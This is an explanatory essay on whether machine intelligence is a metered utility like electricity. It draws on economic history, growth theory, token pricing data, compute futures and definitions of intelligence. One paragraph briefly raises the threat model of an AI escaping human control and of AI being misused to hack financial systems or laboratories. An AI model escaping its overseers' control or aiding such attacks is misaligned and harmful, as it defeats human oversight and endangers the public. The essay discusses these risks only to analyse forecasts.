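# Is intelligence a utility like electricity or telecommunications? The economic and philosophical arguments, and what they mean for forecasts of transformative AI

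## What people mean when they call intelligence a utility

People who call intelligence a utility mean that machine intelligence is turning into a service like mains electricity, running water or the telephone, which a few large suppliers provide to everybody else and charge for according to use. Companies that sell AI describe their business this way. Economists use a related comparison when they estimate how much AI will add to output, because electricity is their standard example of a technology that spread through a whole economy.

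Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known recent statement of the idea that intelligence is a utility on 11 March 2026, at an infrastructure summit in Washington run by the asset manager BlackRock (covered in Lichtenberg 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, he told Adebayo Ogunlesi, an OpenAI board member, that the company foresaw intelligence as a utility like electricity or water, where "people buy it from us on a meter". IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* adds that Altman expected the core business of firms like his to be selling tokens, the words and fragments of words in which AI providers count text.

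Altman also said that he wanted intelligence to become "too cheap to meter". He had been using the phrase since at least July 2025, when it appeared in the headline of Lichtenberg (2025), *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI's next frontier, Sam Altman says*. It comes from the energy industry, where, as Altman admitted, it "didn't quite work". The two remarks are hard to reconcile, since a firm that bills by the meter has little reason to want a price too low to be worth metering. Perhaps the meter is the method of billing and the slogan an ambition about price. According to Gizmodo, Altman worried that if suppliers build too little computing power, they must either charge more for each token or leave some demand unmet.

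### From shared computers to purchasable IQ

The idea of computing as a utility predates today's AI products. In 1961, at the centennial celebrations of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that society might someday organise computing as a public utility, like the telephone system. In April 1959, the cover of a computing magazine had already carried the line *Computer Power: A Public Utility?* (1959). Time-sharing made the idea plausible by letting one large computer switch among many people at terminals so quickly that each seemed to have the whole machine. McCarthy (1983) later reviewed his prediction in *Old and New Models of the Computerized World of the Future*. He had expected time-sharing to dominate by 1965, but Stanford's undergraduates did not switch to it until 1976.

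Martin Greenberger, an associate professor at MIT's management school, tested the analogy more carefully than most people who have used it since. In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Greenberger (1964) wrote that electricity and computation share a kind of universality, since electricity can run machinery, carry messages or light a room, and computation can balance accounts, steer instruments or play games. He then listed three ways the analogy fails.

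- Anyone can flip a switch, whereas computers were remote and forbidding.
- Electrical appliances have their functions built into them and draw the same current from the wall, whereas a general-purpose computer does nearly all the work itself and uses the terminal only to pass information in and out.
- Electricity is a uniform product that needs no guidance from the customer on its way, whereas the user steers a computation as it runs.

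Cheap personal devices and better software have largely removed the obstacle of access. The other two differences have, if anything, grown. When a customer sends a question to a language model, the supplier's machines do the computing, and the customer's phone does little more than Greenberger's terminal did. In *The Computer Utility and the Community* (1967), Robert Fano, also of MIT, compared computer utilities with electric drills and vacuum cleaners. He expected shared computers to strengthen minds as power tools had strengthened muscles, by acting as "a knowledgeable and skillful assistant".

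Personal computers then put the machine on the customer's own desk, and the idea came back only when computing moved to remote data centres. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, revived it for AI in an article that History of Information's *Three Breakthroughs that Finally Unleashed AI on the World* dates to 27 October 2014. In a passage reprinted by the blog Really Duck Soup (2014), Kelly predicted a "common utility", similar to Amazon's rented computing, that would supply as much IQ as the customer wanted and be "supremely boring". In his own summary, *How to Use Artificial Intelligence*, he predicted that people would buy as much IQ as they needed on demand and that only two or three large providers would survive. Kelly (2010), in *A New Kind of Mind*, had already proposed applying machine intelligence wherever people now apply electricity, but predicted that the change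 would be "hundreds of times more disruptive" than electrification.

Andrew Ng's slogan, "AI is the new electricity", was about how widely AI would change industry, not about selling it by the meter. Ng was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, and Synced's *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017) dates his talk at Stanford to 25 January of that year. insideHPC's *Andrew Ng on why Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017) quotes him as saying that electricity had transformed agriculture, transport, communication and manufacturing, and that AI was ready to do as much across industries. In Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Andrew Ng* (2017), he calls talent the scarcest resource, because each firm has to adapt AI to its own business and cannot simply download a package.

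Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who also directed AI at Tesla, joined the two ideas in June 2025 in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. He started from Ng's phrase and developed the comparison part by part. He likened a laboratory's spending on training a model to the cost of building the grid, and its running costs to the cost of supplying current. Customers pay per million tokens and, as with a power company, expect quick response, few interruptions and steady quality. Services that let them change from one model to another correspond to the switch that moves a house from the grid to a battery. In his own outline of the talk, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, Karpathy wrote that language models also have properties of chip factories and operating systems, and that they reach users like utilities only "for now".

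### Three claims inside one word

People who call intelligence a utility use the word in three different senses. A utility can mean a metered service, which the supplier delivers continuously and charges for by the amount used. It can mean an input that nearly every industry uses, which is what Ng meant when he compared AI to electricity. In law it often means a company that must serve everyone in its territory on terms that a public authority approves.

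A product can be metered, used across the economy, or subject to a duty to serve without being all three. Petrol is metered, and until recently almost every business depended on it, but a filling station has no general duty to serve a district. Steam power changed many industries without being metered, because factories bought the engines outright. City taxis are metered and in many places must take any passenger, but they have not been a source of growth comparable to electricity. AI as firms now sell it is a metered service and is becoming an input used everywhere. Whether its suppliers should have a duty to serve is a legal and political question that metering and wide use don't settle.

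Public argument still moves between these meanings. Altman returned to the electricity comparison on 2 September 2026, when he told ministers of the G20 group of large economies, meeting in North Carolina, that refusing AI would be about as bad an idea as refusing electricity a century ago. He apologised for the analogy and conceded that he was defending his own business, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que usar la IA “no es negociable”* (2026). His comparison treats AI as an input used everywhere. *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, a South African column in The Citizen, accepted the comparison and added a conclusion Altman had left out, that AI needs strict rules just as electricity comes with safety codes, licensed electricians and compliance certificates. Gizmodo took Altman's March remark as a tacit admission that governments would have to subsidise AI.

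Neither inference follows from the word "utility" alone. According to Greenberger, electricity companies became regulated utilities because their equipment was expensive and their distribution network was fixed in place, so rival suppliers would have laid wasteful duplicate lines. He doubted that computing would need its own wires, since telephone lines already existed, but thought the cost of writing the software might favour a regulated monopoly anyway. Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Coming Computer Utility* (1967) that the law was not ready for computer utilities. They would be both communications companies, which were then heavily regulated in the United States, and computer companies, which were not. The case for regulating AI suppliers likewise has to rest on their costs, their number and the harm their product can do.

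### What power and communication do for an economy

A power network carries energy, which lets a firm put a motor, lamp or furnace wherever the work is without building its own engine house, and so replaces muscle and steam in physical tasks. A communication network carries messages, which lets buyers find distant sellers and head offices direct distant branches. Unlike an extra kilowatt-hour, each new subscriber makes the network more useful to the others. Most of the gain from both networks occurs outside the industries that run them. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) writes in *AI and the Economy* that the greatest benefits of electrification came from higher productivity in almost every other industry, and expects AI to follow a similar path. Users of both networks must still decide what to make or say. Altman described AI in the same way at the G20 meeting, saying that OpenAI would provide the engine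 and users would have to work out which problems to apply it to.

### The terms economists use

The economist's version of "an input used everywhere" is a general-purpose technology, which by the usual criteria spreads across most industries, keeps improving for a long time after its introduction, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity meets all three criteria. It reached factories, farms and homes, generation and motors became cheaper and better over decades, and it led to appliances and production lines that depended on it. Steam engines and computers are other common examples. The definition doesn't cover billing or regulation, and it doesn't specify how large the effect on growth will be.

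The traditional factors of production, or basic inputs to output, are labour and capital. Electricity is normally neither, because a bakery buys it and uses it up, as it does flour. AI is harder to classify. Zeytoon-Nejad treats it as capital, because firms build it by investment and own it, and also as "synthetic labor", because it does work such as translation, programming and document review. This choice matters because it determines how much of the economy cheaper AI can affect.

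An input's economic reach can be measured by its cost share, the part of total spending, or of a country's gross domestic product (GDP), that goes to it. If an input makes up 2% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy saves roughly 0.2%. Slides by the Stanford economist Charles Jones for a reunion at the university's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) apply this logic to an extreme case. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so even an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer, as long as everything else people need stays scarce. An AI that is just another input firms buy, like power or telephones, faces this kind of limit. The limit is much higher for an AI that can stand in for workers, because wages are more than half of income in most rich countries.

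Total factor productivity is the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. In its simplest form the accounting runs

$$g_Y = s_K\,g_K + s_L\,g_L + g_A,$$

where $g_Y$ is the growth rate of output, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of capital and labour, $s_K$ and $s_L$ are their shares of income, and $g_A$, the remainder, is total factor productivity. Suppose capital grows by 3% a year with a share of 0.4 and labour by 1% with a share of 0.6. Together they account for 1.8% growth, and if output in fact grows by 2.8%, productivity gets the credit for the last point. Economists usually read the remainder as better technology and better organisation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, trace much of it to automation. In their preliminary estimates machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the level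 of single tasks, so that each task handed from people to machines joins the faster track.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. That is a higher bar than being a general-purpose technology. The internet, for example, meets the criteria for one, but few economic historians would rank it with the industrial revolution.

### The latest of a series, or a break with it

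On one view, AI is the newest general-purpose technology and will behave like the earlier ones. In slides for a talk at the International Monetary Fund, Jones observes that American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Those inventions may have kept growth from slowing. In his most pessimistic reading, AI is the next great idea and will hold growth at 2% for a while longer. Supporters of this view can also point out that electricity and computers were adopted slowly, each taking about fifty years to change the economy.

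The opposing view is that AI differs in kind from a utility because it does what people do. A person has to decide what an electric motor should drive, but a system that can plan, write and judge may take over the deciding too. If it can do research, it may also speed up the discovery of new technology, including better AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) lists four features that make AI likely to be highly transformative: it can be used in virtually every sector, it substitutes directly for cognitive work, it can act without human intervention, and it might improve itself. Electricity shares only the first. Altman seems to hold a version of this view alongside the utility comparison. According to Lichtenberg, he conceded at the same March summit that AI was upsetting the balance between labour and capital and that nobody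 knew what to do about it.

The disagreement is older than today's models. Wladawsky-Berger (2014), discussing Kelly's article, asked whether AI was the next generation of tools, like electricity and cars, or something radically different because it embodies intelligence. He thought it was a tool, and there was little evidence against that view at the time. The systems of 2026 can write software and carry out long tasks, which makes his confidence harder to share. They do not refute his view, because a tool can be very capable and still need someone to direct it.

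Jones partly agrees with both sides. In an early abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he calls AI "simply the latest" general-purpose technology in one sense, but grants that this time may be different because automating intelligence could have broader effects. In the current version (Jones, 2026), he says that faster growth is distinctly possible but expects "weak links" to delay it. These are tasks that stay scarce and limit total output however abundant everything else becomes. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but somebody still has to choose which matrix to invert. So AI could differ in kind from electricity and still produce ordinary growth figures for many years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reads Jones this way.

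Growth forecasts depend on how long the weak links last. In the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's work, nearly every task improves at the pace of computer chips, and growth rises to 13% a year by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor agrees with much of Jones's reasoning but expects at least 30% by the same date, a rate that economists call explosive growth. The blogger attributes the gap to disagreement about how general AI will become, since AI that can learn any task would leave few weak links for people to fill. O'Neill and colleagues find the same divide across the wider literature. Estimates of a few per cent of extra GDP over a decade mostly assume slow adoption and the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4 (2023), while forecasts of explosive growth assume machines that match people at almost every intellectual task and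 then improve themselves.

Whether AI is a utility or something different in kind also affects forecasts of catastrophe, though less obviously. An AI can escape human control only if it is more than a service that waits for requests, so the fear of losing control depends on the claim of a difference in kind. Misuse does not require such a difference. Jones points out that weak links may bring the dangers forward even as they delay the benefits, since damage to a single link can break a chain. Someone using an AI that is superhuman only at programming could do great harm by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory, long before machines can do enough of the economy's other work to make it grow much faster.

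## What the meter measures, and whether intelligence is a uniform commodity

Metered billing requires a unit to count. Electricity companies count kilowatt-hours, telephone and internet companies count minutes and gigabytes, and AI companies count tokens. All of these units work for billing, but they differ in whether one supplier's unit can replace another's, whether buyers can store or resell it, and how well the count measures what the buyer received.

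A kilowatt-hour is the energy that a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. Grid operators hold voltage and frequency within narrow limits, so a household that changes supplier notices no difference in its electricity. Power is less uniform across times and places. It usually costs more to produce on a winter evening than at three in the morning, and cheap power in one region can't reach another if the lines between them are full. But batteries can store power, at some loss, and traders resell it in bulk every day.

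Communication units are less uniform. A gigabyte is always a billion bytes, but one that arrives in bursts over a crowded mobile network is little use for a video call. Nobody can store a line's spare capacity, though small phone brands buy minutes and data wholesale and resell them.

Tokens are even less standardized. Suppliers cut text into tokens by different rules, so the same page can have different token counts at two companies, and the models differ widely in ability. A customer can save an answer and copy it for free, which nobody can do with electricity, but cannot store thinking for future questions. Resale does exist. OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, charges a fee of about 5% for passing on their requests.

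| | Kilowatt-hour | Minute or gigabyte | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can another supplier's unit replace it? | Yes, at the same place and time | Mostly, if speed and coverage match | At best when both suppliers run the same model |
| Can the buyer store it? | Yes, at a loss | No, only the content | No, only the answer |
| Can the buyer resell it? | Yes | Yes, wholesale | Yes, through marketplaces |
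| What does the count show? | Energy received | Traffic carried | Text processed, right or wrong |

A defender of the utility comparison can reply that a kilowatt-hour doesn't measure what people want either. People want light, and a kilowatt-hour runs an old 100-watt bulb for ten hours or an equally bright LED for about three days. But the customer owns the bulb, can read its rating and can buy a better one. With a language model, the supplier also owns the machine that uses the units, a difference Greenberger had noticed in 1964, so the supplier's machine determines how many units a job takes. Similarly, when a taxi driver picks the route and charges by the mile, the meter can be accurate and the passenger still may not know whether the trip was longer than necessary.

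### How suppliers bill a call

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the companies that run models charge for them. Suppliers quote a price per million tokens for each of up to four kinds of token. Input (or prompt) tokens are the text the customer sends, and output (or completion) tokens are the text the model writes back. Reasoning tokens are the intermediate steps that some models write before answering. Cached tokens are stretches of input, such as standing instructions, that the supplier has already processed for an earlier call and can reuse cheaply. Output costs more than input because a model reads a prompt in one pass but writes its answer one token at a time. The median supplier charges three times as much for output as for input, and the multiple is larger for more capable models.

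Suppose a law firm asks a model whether a short contract contains an unusual clause. The firm sends 2,000 tokens of contract and the 8,000 tokens of house rules it includes in every request. The model reasons for 4,000 tokens and answers in 500. In 2025, OpenRouter customers paid on average about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, so the example uses $1 and $3. It also assumes that cached input costs a tenth as much as new input and that the supplier charges for reasoning at the output rate.

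| Part of the call | Tokens | Price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 2,000 | $1.00 | $0.0020 |
| Cached input | 8,000 | $0.10 | $0.0008 |
| Reasoning | 4,000 | $3.00 | $0.0120 |
| Answer | 500 | $3.00 | $0.0015 |
| Total | 14,500 | | $0.0163 |

The whole call costs under two cents. About three-quarters of that is for reasoning, and less than a tenth is for the 500 tokens the lawyer reads. A rival model that costs twice as much for every kind of token but needs only 1,000 tokens of reasoning to reach the same answer would cost $0.0146 for this job, about 10% less despite its higher prices.

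### What buyers pay for ability

Demirer and colleagues studied this market using two data sets. From OpenRouter they collected daily prices since July 2023 and daily token counts since January 2025 for several hundred models. From Microsoft's Azure cloud service they obtained records of which models each business customer used from July 2023 to June 2025. They measured models' ability with the Intelligence Index, which the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and similar skills. Neither data set represents the whole market. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies, and programming makes up nearly half of their recent use.

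For their best-known result, they grouped models by index score and tracked the price of the cheapest model in each group. For models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system of 2023, the lowest price per token fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. But the average price that customers paid hardly moved during 2025, because they kept switching to better models. The median token sold came from a model with an index score of 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year. Electricity customers can't spend their savings on more capable kilowatt-hours in the same way.

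At almost any score, the most expensive models cost up to 100 times as much as the cheapest. If intelligence were a uniform commodity, models with the same score should cost about the same. Across the 152 models in the price analysis, a model one point higher on the index (here on a scale of 0 to 100) costs 3.9% more on average, but differences in score alone account for only about a tenth of the variation in price.

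Part of the rest depends on who controls the model. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone with the hardware can run them, cost 87% to 90% less than closed models of equal measured ability. Yet Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the open-weight share of tokens is consistently below 30%, although their own weekly series climbs from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August before dropping back to 25% in December. Perhaps the index misses abilities that matter to customers, or perhaps customers distrust the cheaper models because of brand, privacy or support. The researchers can't separate these explanations.

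The revised paper, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, uses only OpenRouter data. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis still estimate that prices fell roughly a thousandfold and that the open-weight discount is about 90%.

Launches of new models also test whether units are interchangeable. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Buyers treated the two Claude models as close substitutes for each other but not for the rival models. These are before-and-after comparisons, so another event in the same weeks could have distorted them. But a similar pattern appeared when Claude 4 Sonnet came out, and some customers stayed with the older version.

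Even a single open-weight model is not quite one product. Dozens of companies may run the same parameters, and for some models the standard deviation of their prices is as much as 1.7 times the average price. Speed explains some of this variation, since about one offer in seven runs more than five times as fast as the slowest offer for the same model. Prices also change most often in the market for open-weight models, as one would expect of a commodity. But the commodity is the output of one particular model, and other models have their own prices.

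### What the price elasticity implies for spending

Demirer and colleagues also asked how much more people buy when tokens get cheaper. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1% change in price. It decides what happens to total spending. If buyers purchase a quantity $Q = A\,p^{-\varepsilon}$ at price $p$, where $A$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the elasticity, then they spend

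$$S = p\,Q = A\,p^{\,1-\varepsilon}.$$

A price cut raises spending when $\varepsilon$ is above 1 and lowers it when $\varepsilon$ is below 1. The same threshold determines whether the Jevons paradox occurs, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. For AI, the paradox would mean that models needing less computing per task end up using more computing overall.

Comparing prices and sales directly would mislead, because better models cost more and also sell more. So the economists compared companies that offered the same open-weight model on the same day, and controlled for lasting differences between them. They found a price elasticity of −1.11, which means a company that cut its price by 10% would sell about 12% more tokens and take in about 1% more money. Halving the price would slightly more than double the tokens sold and increase revenue by 8%.

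The estimate of 1.11 doesn't apply to the whole market. A company that cuts its price wins some of its extra sales from other companies running the same model, so the elasticity for all tokens together must be smaller. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox probably doesn't hold in the short run. If the market-wide elasticity were 0.5, for example, halving every price would raise use by 41% and cut total spending by 29%. The estimate of 1.11 is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5. Some of the response may not come from customers, because OpenRouter's software automatically favours cheaper companies when users leave the choice to it.

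The long run could look very different, since a firm that ignores a price cut this week may build a new product around cheap tokens next year. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that Demirer and colleagues cite, estimated that businesses' spending on direct access to models more than doubled in the first half of 2025, reaching $8.4 billion after starting the year at $3.5 billion. Lower prices may have caused some of that growth, but so may better models and curiosity, and the estimate doesn't separate these causes.

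### Paying for tokens or paying for the job

A customer who wants a finished job cares about a different price. If a call costs $c$, succeeds with probability $q$, and the customer pays $h$ to check each attempt and retries after a failure, the expected cost of one good result is

$$\frac{c+h}{q}.$$

In the law firm's case, $c$ was under two cents. If a lawyer on $120 an hour spends one minute checking the answer, $h$ is $2.00, more than a hundred times the token bill. A model that is right 90% of the time then costs about $2.24 per good answer, and one that is right 60% of the time costs $3.36, so the firm should choose the more reliable model even at twenty times the token price. The token price matters much more when cheap software can do the checking, for example by running a test on code.

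Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) came closer to this measure in *The Price of Progress* by pricing whole runs of benchmark tests. They estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, whereas the thousandfold fall in the token price of GPT-4-level ability works out at roughly thirtyfold a year. The two studies cover different models and levels of ability, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect a gap in this direction if newer models use more tokens to reach their answers. Gundlach and colleagues also noted that much of the progress on hard tests has come from using more expensive models.

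Customers have noticed, and in June 2026 Altman conceded that the cost of tokens had become a "huge issue", according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). He also said that the heaviest user inside OpenAI used about 100 billion tokens a month. At $1 per million tokens, before any discount for cached text, that would cost $100,000 a month.

Seven months after describing intelligence as something people would buy on a meter, Sam Altman rejected the token as a measure of business value. He spoke on 29 October 2026 to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, for Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). The Hans India's *Sam Altman Questions AI Token-Based Pricing, Calls Tokens ‘Fake’ Business Units* quotes him as saying, "Tokens are fake, from a business value point of view." OpenAI had planned to drop the token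 with its next generation of models and quote one price for a whole task, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), but customers objected strongly.

Altman said he asked a few people whether they would pay more for the same output if the bill came in consistent tokens, even inflated ones. They said yes, because they feared that without a count the supplier would overcharge them in the long run. A token bill gives customers a number they can compare from month to month and dispute, though it doesn't show what an answer is worth. A price per task would require the buyer and seller to agree on when a task is finished and whether the result is good enough, which is harder. That may be easy for a routine translation, but it could be difficult for a legal opinion.

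### A futures market in chip-hours

If neither tokens nor finished tasks make a good standard unit, traders can try the hardware instead. On 11 August 2026 CME Group (2026), which runs the largest American futures exchanges, announced two futures contracts on the rent of AI chips, to start on 5 October if regulators approved. A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date, so an AI company worried about rising rents can lock in its costs. One contract covers a month's rent of Nvidia's H100 chip, and the other covers a month's rent of its newer B200. Both follow price indexes from the data firm Silicon Data. CME's head of energy products compared the plan to oil's move from one-off deals to a worldwide futures market.

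Trading did not start. The regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, first extended its review to 9 November, according to Sachwert Magazin's *Die Milliardenfrage hinter dem KI-Rohstoff Rechenleistung* (2026). In November it decided to take at least 60 more days, which delays the first trades until early 2027 at the soonest, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026). The regulator mainly worried that rents are opaque and that a few dominant suppliers could manipulate them. Bautzer's *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026) reports that CME's chief, Terry Duffy, complained of a double standard, saying the prediction-market company Kalshi already offered a similar product. 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, which also relays the *Financial Times* report, states that Kalshi had only announced plans.

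Regulation aside, computing power is hard to standardize. Sachwert Magazin reports that chip owners and customers often negotiate rents individually, and that the price depends on contract length, location and the equipment around the chip. Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية* adds that an hour on an H100, at about $2.77, is no substitute for an hour on a B200, at about $5.86, which is why CME needed two contracts. It also cites a precedent from communications, the attempt from 1999 to build a market in internet bandwidth. Reliability and quality varied too much for traders to agree on a standard unit, and the attempt collapsed along with Enron, the energy company that had backed it.

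Even a successful market of this kind would standardise chip time, not intelligence. The number of tokens a chip produces in an hour depends on the model and the software, and the value of those tokens also depends on the model. According to Al Bayan, the rent of an H100 fell from $8 an hour in early 2024 to under $2 in late 2025, a factor of a little over four. Over a roughly similar period, the price of GPT-4-level output fell a thousandfold. Newer chips account for some of the difference, but much of it must have come from smaller models, better software and thinner profit margins, none of which would show up in the contract. An electricity future settles on the price of power, while a chip future is closer to a contract on the rent of a generator. It would protect a company that rents chips much better than one that buys model output.

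### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

Billing problems might only mean that nobody has found the right unit for intelligence yet, but intelligence might also have no units, which would be a harder problem.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt to define it as a single quantity in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote the score of an agent $\pi$ as

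$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates $\mu$, so simpler environments count for more. An agent that does well in many environments scores high, whether it is a person, an animal or a program.

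The formula shows that one number for intelligence is at least a coherent idea, but it doesn't provide a meter, because nobody can compute $K$ in general and the scores depend on the programming language used to measure a program's length. More importantly for the comparison with utilities, the scores don't add. Ten kilowatt-hours and ten more make twenty, but two agents that each score 0.4 don't amount to one that scores 0.8. Physicists distinguish quantities like energy, which add up, from quantities like temperature, which don't. Intelligence on Legg and Hutter's definition behaves like temperature, and so does IQ, which ranks a person against a population. Kelly's prediction that people would buy as much IQ as they needed confuses these two kinds of quantity. A customer can choose how clever a model to use and then how much of its output to buy, but the meter measures only the amount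 of output.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued against measuring intelligence by performance, because a developer can produce skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns limited experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. He also held that such a measure makes sense only relative to some range of tasks, which for practical purposes should be the human range. On his definition, AI companies mostly sell skill that their models acquired before the customer used them. That doesn't matter to someone who needs a translation, but it matters more when the job is new and the model has to learn.

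Today's combined indices sit between these positions. Artificial Analysis averages several tests into one figure, and Demirer and colleagues report that scores on the separate tests are highly correlated, which is the best evidence for treating ability as roughly one thing. Psychologists long ago found the same pattern in people, who tend to do well on one mental test if they do well on others. With models, though, the correlation may partly reflect differences in age and size. Newer and larger models beat older and smaller ones at nearly everything, so scores collected over several years will be correlated even if models of the same generation have quite different strengths. Demirer and colleagues also warn that the index may not be a true scale, so a step from 20 to 21 needn't be worth the same as a step from 60 to 61.

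Customers' choices suggest that the differences are real. No model leads in every kind of use on OpenRouter, and models with similar scores lead in different ones. The models customers choose have an average score of 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Firms also tend to rely on one model. On Azure, slightly more than half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the rest sent more than 90% of their tokens to one.

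The strongest argument that intelligence can come in amounts is a recent one. If a model can solve harder problems simply by spending more tokens on them, then more tokens produce better work, and the meter measures something closer to intelligence. According to 虎嗅网's report of the October interview, Altman put the computing cost of a single proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, at about $10 million. He also said he would rather have a trillion AIs slightly above human level than one super-intelligent system, a preference that makes most sense if many moderately clever workers can do what one brilliant worker does. They sometimes can, as in a search that splits into thousands of separate attempts and has a reliable way to recognise success, where every extra attempt helps. Mathematics suits this well because a proof is much easier to check than to find.

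But the exchange rate depends on the problem and on the model. Probably no number of tokens from the models of 2023 would have solved the problems that leading models solve now. Buyers seem to agree, since they spent their savings from falling prices on better models when they could have bought far more output from the old ones. Wheat and crude oil trade well in grades because everyone agrees how to test the grade and buyers treat two loads of the same grade as the same thing. Neither condition holds yet for machine intelligence.

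## How much a cheaper input can raise output

A thousandfold price cut, such as the one for GPT-4-level output, could make a country slightly richer or many times richer. The size of the gain depends mainly on how much of the economy's work the cheap input does and how heavily output relies on inputs that stay scarce.

### The value of a small improvement

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that small improvements are surprisingly easy to value. Suppose the firms in one industry become 1% more efficient, meaning that they produce 1% more from the same inputs. Total output then rises by 1% multiplied by that industry's sales as a share of GDP. In symbols,

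$$\Delta\log Y \approx \lambda_i\,\Delta\log A_i,$$

where $Y$ is total output, $A_i$ is the efficiency of industry $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is its sales divided by GDP.

Baqaee explains in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (2025) that, for a small change in a competitive economy, the effect of a cheaper input on output doesn't depend on the length of supply chains or on how easily customers can switch to something else. Each customer, such as a bakery, keeps buying electricity until the last kilowatt-hour adds no more to its earnings than it costs. The price therefore shows what one more unit is worth to any customer, and an industry's sales add up that worth across the economy. The sales figure already includes the gains that bakers make from cheaper power, so adding those gains separately would count them twice.

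The shares differ widely. Electricity production has sales of roughly 4% of American GDP (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*). Telephone and internet service accounts for a few per cent at most in rich countries. Labour's share, measured by the wage bill, is much larger. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of income in American private business at 42% in 2023, which leaves 58% for labour, down from an average of 65% since 1950. So a 10% improvement in power generation would raise GDP by about 0.4%, while a tool that made every worker 10% more productive would raise it by nearly 6%.

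AI fits poorly with both of the theorem's assumptions, competitive markets and small changes. Baqaee notes that when sellers have market power, their sales no longer measure what extra output is worth, and moving workers or machines between uses can itself raise or lower total output. This may matter for the companies that sell the best models, but a thousandfold change in price is a much bigger problem for the theorem.

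### From a small improvement to an unlimited one

If an input kept a constant 2% share of spending while its supply grew a thousandfold, output would rise by about 15%, and would keep rising without limit as supply grew. In practice the share changes as the input becomes abundant, and the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, determines whether it rises or falls. When an input's price falls by 1% relative to everything else, its relative use rises by $\sigma$ per cent. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the input's share shrinks, for the same reason that a price cut lowers total spending on tokens when the price elasticity is below 1.

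Economists usually write this with a production function that has the same $\sigma$ everywhere:

$$Y^{\rho}=a\,X^{\rho}+b\,Z^{\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $X$ is the input that becomes cheap, $Z$ is everything else, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. When $\sigma$ is below 1, $\rho$ is negative. In competitive markets the cost share of $X$ is $s=aX^{\rho}/Y^{\rho}$. If the supply of $X$ grows by a factor $m$ while $Z$ stays the same, dividing the new output by the old gives

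$$\frac{Y'}{Y}=\bigl(1-s+s\,m^{\rho}\bigr)^{1/\rho}.$$

As $m$ grows without limit, $m^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero, because $\rho$ is negative. What remains is the ceiling:

$$\frac{Y'}{Y}=(1-s)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}.$$

If $\sigma=0.5$ and an input has a 2% share of spending, using ten times as much of it raises output by 1.8%. Using a thousand times as much raises output by 2.0%, and an infinite amount adds almost nothing further. After the tenfold increase, the input's share of spending has fallen from 2% to 0.2%, so making it even cheaper saves little. For an input with a 60% share, about the size of all labour, an infinite amount would multiply output by 2.5.

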